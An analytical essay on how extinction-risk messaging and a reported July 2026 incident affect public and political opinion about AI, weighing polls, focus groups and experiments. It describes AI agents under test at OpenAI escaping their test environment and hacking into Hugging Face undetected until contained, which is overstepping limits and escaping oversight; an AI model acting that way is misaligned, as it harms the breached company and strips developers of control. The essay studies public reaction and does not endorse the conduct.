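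*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories by May 2026, and that about half of the politicians who hadn't already supported it signed after a meeting. The post calls this one of the fastest such campaigns in recent British history. Its writers declare a conflict of interest, as they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. Their comparison also mixes types of politician. Only about 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs, or roughly three a month, while a campaign for a referendum on the European Union signed up 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a month. However, the referendum campaign had a popular cause and well-connected leaders. ControlAI's result is impressive for about three people working on an issue that most politicians had never considered, though it isn't clearly a record.

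The statement that politicians sign is milder than ControlAI's position. It says that leading scientists and executives have called for action on extinction risk, and that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but doesn't mention a ban. The signatures therefore show that politicians will support a statement that mentions extinction, but not that such warnings persuade them to back expensive measures.

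In March 2026, 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency. This is much closer to a policy against catastrophe than an age limit on chatbots is. The House had not yet considered the amendment when the post came out. Nobody has briefed similar politicians about jobs instead, so we can't tell whether the extinction warning won the MPs' support or whether a friendly 45-minute meeting on another subject would have had the same effect.

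### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

People who want to put present harms first often object that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. The editors of *Nature* made this objection in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the objection, in which talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and both draw attention away from the damage AI does today. The paper questions each step. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

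In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

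The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but they suggest that people don't simply dismiss a message about mass death. The experiments couldn't test whether people would avoid reading such a message in everyday life.

The table shows how the same headlines changed beliefs about immediate harms. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so the p-values are corrected for the number of tests.

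| Belief about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI can cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| They are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| They are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact would be large | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
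| Their impact would be large | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. It came close to statistical significance, but the June experiment, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it. A large distraction effect from reading a few headlines therefore looks unlikely. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post welcoming the study, overstates the opposite effect by claiming that the catastrophe headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. The February experiment supports that claim, but the larger June experiment supports it only weakly.

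Participants in every group still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. These are beliefs about AI rather than policy preferences.

Distraction could also happen inside governments and newsrooms, where people have to choose between subjects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction influences funding and regulators' attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument but now says he was wrong at both levels. In remarks quoted in the blog post, he adds that campaigners on extinction and campaigners on present harms have often benefited from each other's work, though they are generally unwilling to cooperate.

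Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy depends instead on people who start out worried about jobs or children coming to support protection against catastrophe. A reader commenting on the blog post notes that concern about present harms might crowd out concern about extinction, even if the reverse doesn't happen. Hoes and Gilardi's study could help to test this because some participants read only about immediate harms, but their article concentrates on whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

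Campaigners may be able to combine warnings about current and future harms. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that presenting current problems first, then emerging ones, then future catastrophe worked with both conservatives and liberals in its focus groups.

### One victim or many

Extinction would kill billions of people, but large numbers often move readers less than one person's story. A survey experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, the UK and Australia tested whether this is true of AI harms. The researchers wrote short stories about harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, dangerous chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Participants rated their concern about AI before and after reading one story.

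Concern rose after every story, and it rose significantly more after the versions with an individual victim. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A story about a harm can therefore raise concern even if the harm hasn't happened.

However, the story was easier to believe because nerve agents exist, and readers can imagine someone using one to kill without accepting anything strange about machines. A story about an AI system escaping human control first has to make the escape believable. The nerve agent story also differed from the others in subject and plot, so its success doesn't mean that hypothetical stories generally work better than true ones.

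Participants found the stories about individuals more vivid, and in a mediation analysis, vividness accounted for the difference in concern. That analysis has the same weakness as the analysis of closeness in the satellite experiment, so it can't prove that vividness was the cause. The experiment is firm evidence that stories about individual victims raise concern more than statistics do, but it didn't measure policy support or action.

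### A lecture at Harvard

The study that found the largest shift in beliefs about extinction had a much weaker design. On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the argument of his book at a public event at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the audience's answers before and after the event, so Soares was studying the effect of his own talk.

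The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so neither figure is a forecast of what will happen.

The 20-point jump makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. The median is the 45th of the 89 answers when they are put in order. If that answer moves up one range, the median jumps by 20 points, even if few other people changed their minds. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them, and 54 gave the same answer twice.

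As in the Michigan experiments, the people who knew least changed their views the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none of the ten self-described experts did. But the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and people who have just heard a surprising argument may decide that they hadn't known much before.

Comparing the same people's answers an hour apart is still useful because their income, politics and personality didn't change in that hour, and major news probably didn't reach them. The event is therefore the obvious reason their answers changed. But the comparison can't show whether their beliefs changed too. They had just listened to a speaker who clearly hoped for high numbers, and anonymous polling reduces the pressure to give such answers but doesn't remove it.

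People who left early could also distort the result. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have walked out unconvinced. To cancel the average rise among the other 89, those 40 would have had to lower their estimates by about 14 points each:

89 × 6.4 ÷ 40 ≈ 14

That seems unlikely, so the rise among the people who came is probably real, at least as a change in what they reported.

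The lecture might affect the public differently, because its audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Attendees may have been unusually open to the argument. But because so many may already have been concerned, a more doubtful audience could shift further.

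A control group would solve only part of this problem. If more people applied than the hall could hold, the organisers could draw lots for the seats and survey both the winners and the losers that evening. Comparing the two groups would show the event's effect on people who wanted to attend, without the effect of answering the same questions twice. To learn how it affects everyone else, researchers would have to recruit a cross-section of the public and pay a random half to attend.

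The Harvard survey didn't ask about any particular law. Wilson did ask about regulation in a small pilot study, after participants had read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation of AI. However, participants rated their own change in opinion, and they may have guessed that the researcher who asked them to read the explanation hoped it would change their minds.

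## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: public opinion after a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. At first, neither company knew. Until then, people who feared losing control of AI had little to show others except arguments and forecasts. The break-in is a precursor of loss of control because the agents went beyond the limits their developer had set, but people then contained them, and the incident fell far short of the feared catastrophe.

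Focus groups reacted strongly when they heard about the Hugging Face break-in. National poll results changed much less, partly because large majorities already wanted rules for AI and partly because many people may not have heard the news.

### Telling people about the break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants listened to a script arguing for safety rules on AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage.

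In the first round, the script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to take catastrophe seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The full extent of the break-in came to light between the two rounds, so Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of what the agents had done. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, they stopped seeing catastrophe as far-fetched.

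That makes sense, because someone who distrusts Altman can dismiss his opinion more easily than an attack by his own company's agents. Still, the company that tested the script published no figures or group sizes, and it had changed more than one part of the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made sceptics more receptive. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which was better received. The groups are a good reason to test the message properly, but they can't show how persuasive it is.

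In the first round, participants also backed all six proposed rules, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The rules included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, an emergency off switch and tighter export controls on chips. Conservatives responded more favourably to these specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. So the account of the break-in made catastrophe more believable to people most of whom already supported the policies.

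### How much support was there to gain?

Polls from June suggest that the focus groups were typical in this respect. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Of those voters, 78% chose mandatory safety standards and 8% chose no regulation. The question named AI evading human control as one of the dangers the standards would address. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one.

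An incident can't raise support much above 89%, but it could turn mild support into strong support or make people care more about the issue, which few voters had ranked highly before 2026. Support for stricter measures had more room to grow. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, only 21% chose the ban.

Some people who were optimistic about AI also wanted more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found in February and March that 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The very positive group had only about 90 people.

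This fear predated the break-in. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Two months later, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of voters in early March 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans.

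### Polls before and after

Polls after the break-in found widespread concern about AI, but each is a single reading and can't show that opinion changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about its poll with the research centre NORC, reported that about 8 in 10 adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 57% called AI bad for society in a poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

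Pollsters can measure a change in opinion only by asking the same question more than once. Reuters/Ipsos did this in August and September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. Quinnipiac did it in March (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*) and again in September. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares October with the previous December, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares early spring with early summer. The table also includes a September poll for Politico, summarised in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The wording in the table is as close to the pollsters' own as their published reports allow.

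| Date (2026) | Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb–20 Mar | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
| 28 Feb–2 Mar | Fox News | How concerned are you that AI will eventually take control of humans? | 52% extremely or very |
| Mid-March | Quinnipiac, in Birnbaum | Will AI do more harm than good, or more good than harm, in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm |
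| 10–11 June | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards |
| 18–19 June | Verasight | Should companies have to publish the safety test results of their most powerful systems? | 89% support |
| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Same as in February–March | 68% too little |
| August | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Is AI having a negative or positive impact on society? | 36% negative |
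| 13–15 Sept | Public First for Politico, in The Blaze | Pause AI development to reduce the risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Mid-September | CBS News | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most do |
| 17–20 Sept | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Same as in August | 39% negative |
| September | AP-NORC, in Fortune | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast |
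| September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Same as in March | 53% more harm |
| October | Navigator Research | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more (60% in Dec 2025) |
| October | ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | How high is the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems? | 73% high |

In June, 89% of respondents supported independent review of powerful AI systems. In September, after the break-in, 86% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The June question included no such trade-off, so the lower September figure doesn't necessarily mean that support fell.

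The Reuters/Ipsos rise from 36% to 39% is a fair comparison, but a small one. Both polls have sampling error, which combines like this:

margin for the change = √(first poll's margin² + second poll's margin²)

The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was similar, the margin for the 3-point rise between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Reuters/Ipsos would need at least 4,000 people in each poll to detect a real 3-point rise reliably. The Straits Times notes that 39% was the highest share since the question began in March, but this is little further evidence of a rise, because one month has to be the highest even if opinion never changes.

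Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, so a true rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The figure had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, so the big increase in pessimism came before the break-in. But the question is a poor test of the break-in's effect on opinion, because it asks about daily life, which the hacking of a company doesn't obviously affect.

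Navigator Research found the largest change, a 6-point rise in the share wanting more regulation. If about 1,000 people answered each time, chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. But the rise took ten months, seven of them before the break-in. Navigator also found that more Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, though it still ranked behind issues such as inflation. If the break-in changed anything, it more plausibly changed people's priorities than their support for rules that nearly everyone already liked.

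### The survey in the field when the story broke

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center was still interviewing Americans for a survey that ran until 19 July. When a survey happens to be running during an event, researchers can compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after, leaving little time for anything else to change.

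The survey is best read as a baseline rather than a measure of how the public reacted to the break-in. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so no respondent could have known the most alarming part. The published results also don't separate out the last four days of responses. If the 668 people in the survey's second half, which began on 7 July, answered at an even rate, only about 200 of them did so after the disclosure. Comparing them with the others in that half could reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more on the regulation question, allowing for the survey's weighting.

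The survey is a good baseline because 1,241 people answered it in both the spring and the summer. Over those four months, their opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points (95% interval 9.0 to 16.1). The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 3.4 points, which could be chance, and the share who expected AI to harm the country did not clearly change. So Americans' views on an AI issue can shift quickly, but the largest shift recorded that summer was about local data centres rather than rogue software.

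The best way to look for an effect of the break-in would be to survey the same people again. Individuals' answers are fairly stable, so this gives a more precise estimate than comparing two separate samples. On the regulation question, the margin of error was 3.7 points instead of 4.7. But even this method couldn't separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of other events over the summer.

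### The break-in or the warnings?

In September a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of that happening within a decade above 10%. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay in favour of slowing down, and Altman and Musk agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. The polls for Politico, CBS and Reuters/Ipsos were all conducted within about a week of Amodei's essay.

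Far more people may have noticed the warnings than the break-in. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. People exaggerate how closely they follow the news, but most of Engagious' participants hadn't heard of the break-in by mid-August. The small rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll came between August and September, when OpenAI's part in the break-in was probably already public. If the rise is real, the warnings are at least as likely to have caused it as the break-in.

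Low awareness alone could hide a strong effect from the polls:

national change = share who heard × average change among them

If 30% of Americans heard about the break-in and it raised fear of AI among them by 10 points, the national figure would rise by 3 points. The focus groups and the polls are therefore compatible, because an account of the incident might persuade people who hear it even though the incident had little effect on national opinion when so few people knew of it.

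Because awareness is low, researchers could also randomly assign people to read about the break-in, the company leaders' warnings, or neither. They could then compare the groups' answers to separate questions about the likelihood of catastrophe, particular laws and the importance of AI to see what, if anything, the incident adds.

Without an experiment, researchers may never be able to fully separate the effect of news about the break-in from the effect of news about company leaders calling for a slowdown. The break-in may be one reason the leaders made those calls. If so, it could have changed the minds of people who never heard of Hugging Face but did hear what Amodei and Altman said afterwards.

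President Trump, by contrast, called the warnings a "hoax". In early March, 58% of Republican voters had told Fox News that they were extremely or very concerned about AI taking control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. In October, 24% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH. The questions differ too much to prove that Republicans became less worried, but the results are consistent with Republicans starting to follow Trump's lead. Even so, 61% of Republicans still wanted more regulation, according to Navigator Research.

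### From a break-in to a catastrophe

In the October poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. At least 40% therefore saw a high risk of hacking, the precursor, without seeing a high risk of extinction.

That position is defensible, given that people contained these agents. People are also concerned about human misuse of AI. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting autonomously.

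*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the seven-country study from the opening section, suggests that AI may resemble nuclear power, where preferences over regulation have been highly sensitive to salient events. It cites research on how the 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant affected acceptance of nuclear energy worldwide. But Fukushima was the kind of harm that opponents of nuclear power had warned about, and people around the world watched it on television. A break-in at a company that most people had never heard of is closer to a safety failure at a reactor that engineers manage to shut down. A large reaction to Fukushima would therefore be a poor guide to the reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, though perhaps a better guide to the reaction to an AI disaster that killed people.

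Nobody yet knows whether any effect of the break-in will last. The newest polls came only about three months after it, and the politician's statement described earlier, about AI and jobs, had no detectable effect after two months.

### Which rules do people choose when AI seems unpredictable?

An incident could also change which rules people want, for instance by making AI seem less predictable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested which rules people prefer, using a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. The survey took place in December 2025, seven months before the break-in.

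Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

- The goal was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

Because respondents had to choose, they couldn't simply approve of everything, as they can in most polls. A proposal was about 12 percentage points more likely to win if its goal was safety. In about 43% of pairs, however, both proposals had the same goal, so it couldn't affect the choice. Leaving those pairs out gives the preference in the rest:

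gap when the goals differ = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.43) ≈ 21 points

The safety proposal therefore won about 60% of the time when the alternative promised innovation, a clear majority but a much narrower margin than 78% to 8%. Preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

People had a stronger preference for safety if they thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable, saw AI as risky, or expected it to affect them badly. Seeing AI as risky made less difference to their views on who should write the rules, or at what level. An incident that frightens people might therefore increase demand for safety without increasing demand for a treaty. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes the two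 leading AI powers will agree on limits. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups feared that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is a little encouraging.

These differences are only correlations, and people who already favour safety may be quicker to call AI unpredictable. The question was also about AI's effects on society, which a person can find hard to predict without thinking about an agent that breaks out of a test. Even before the break-in, 67% of Americans in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control.
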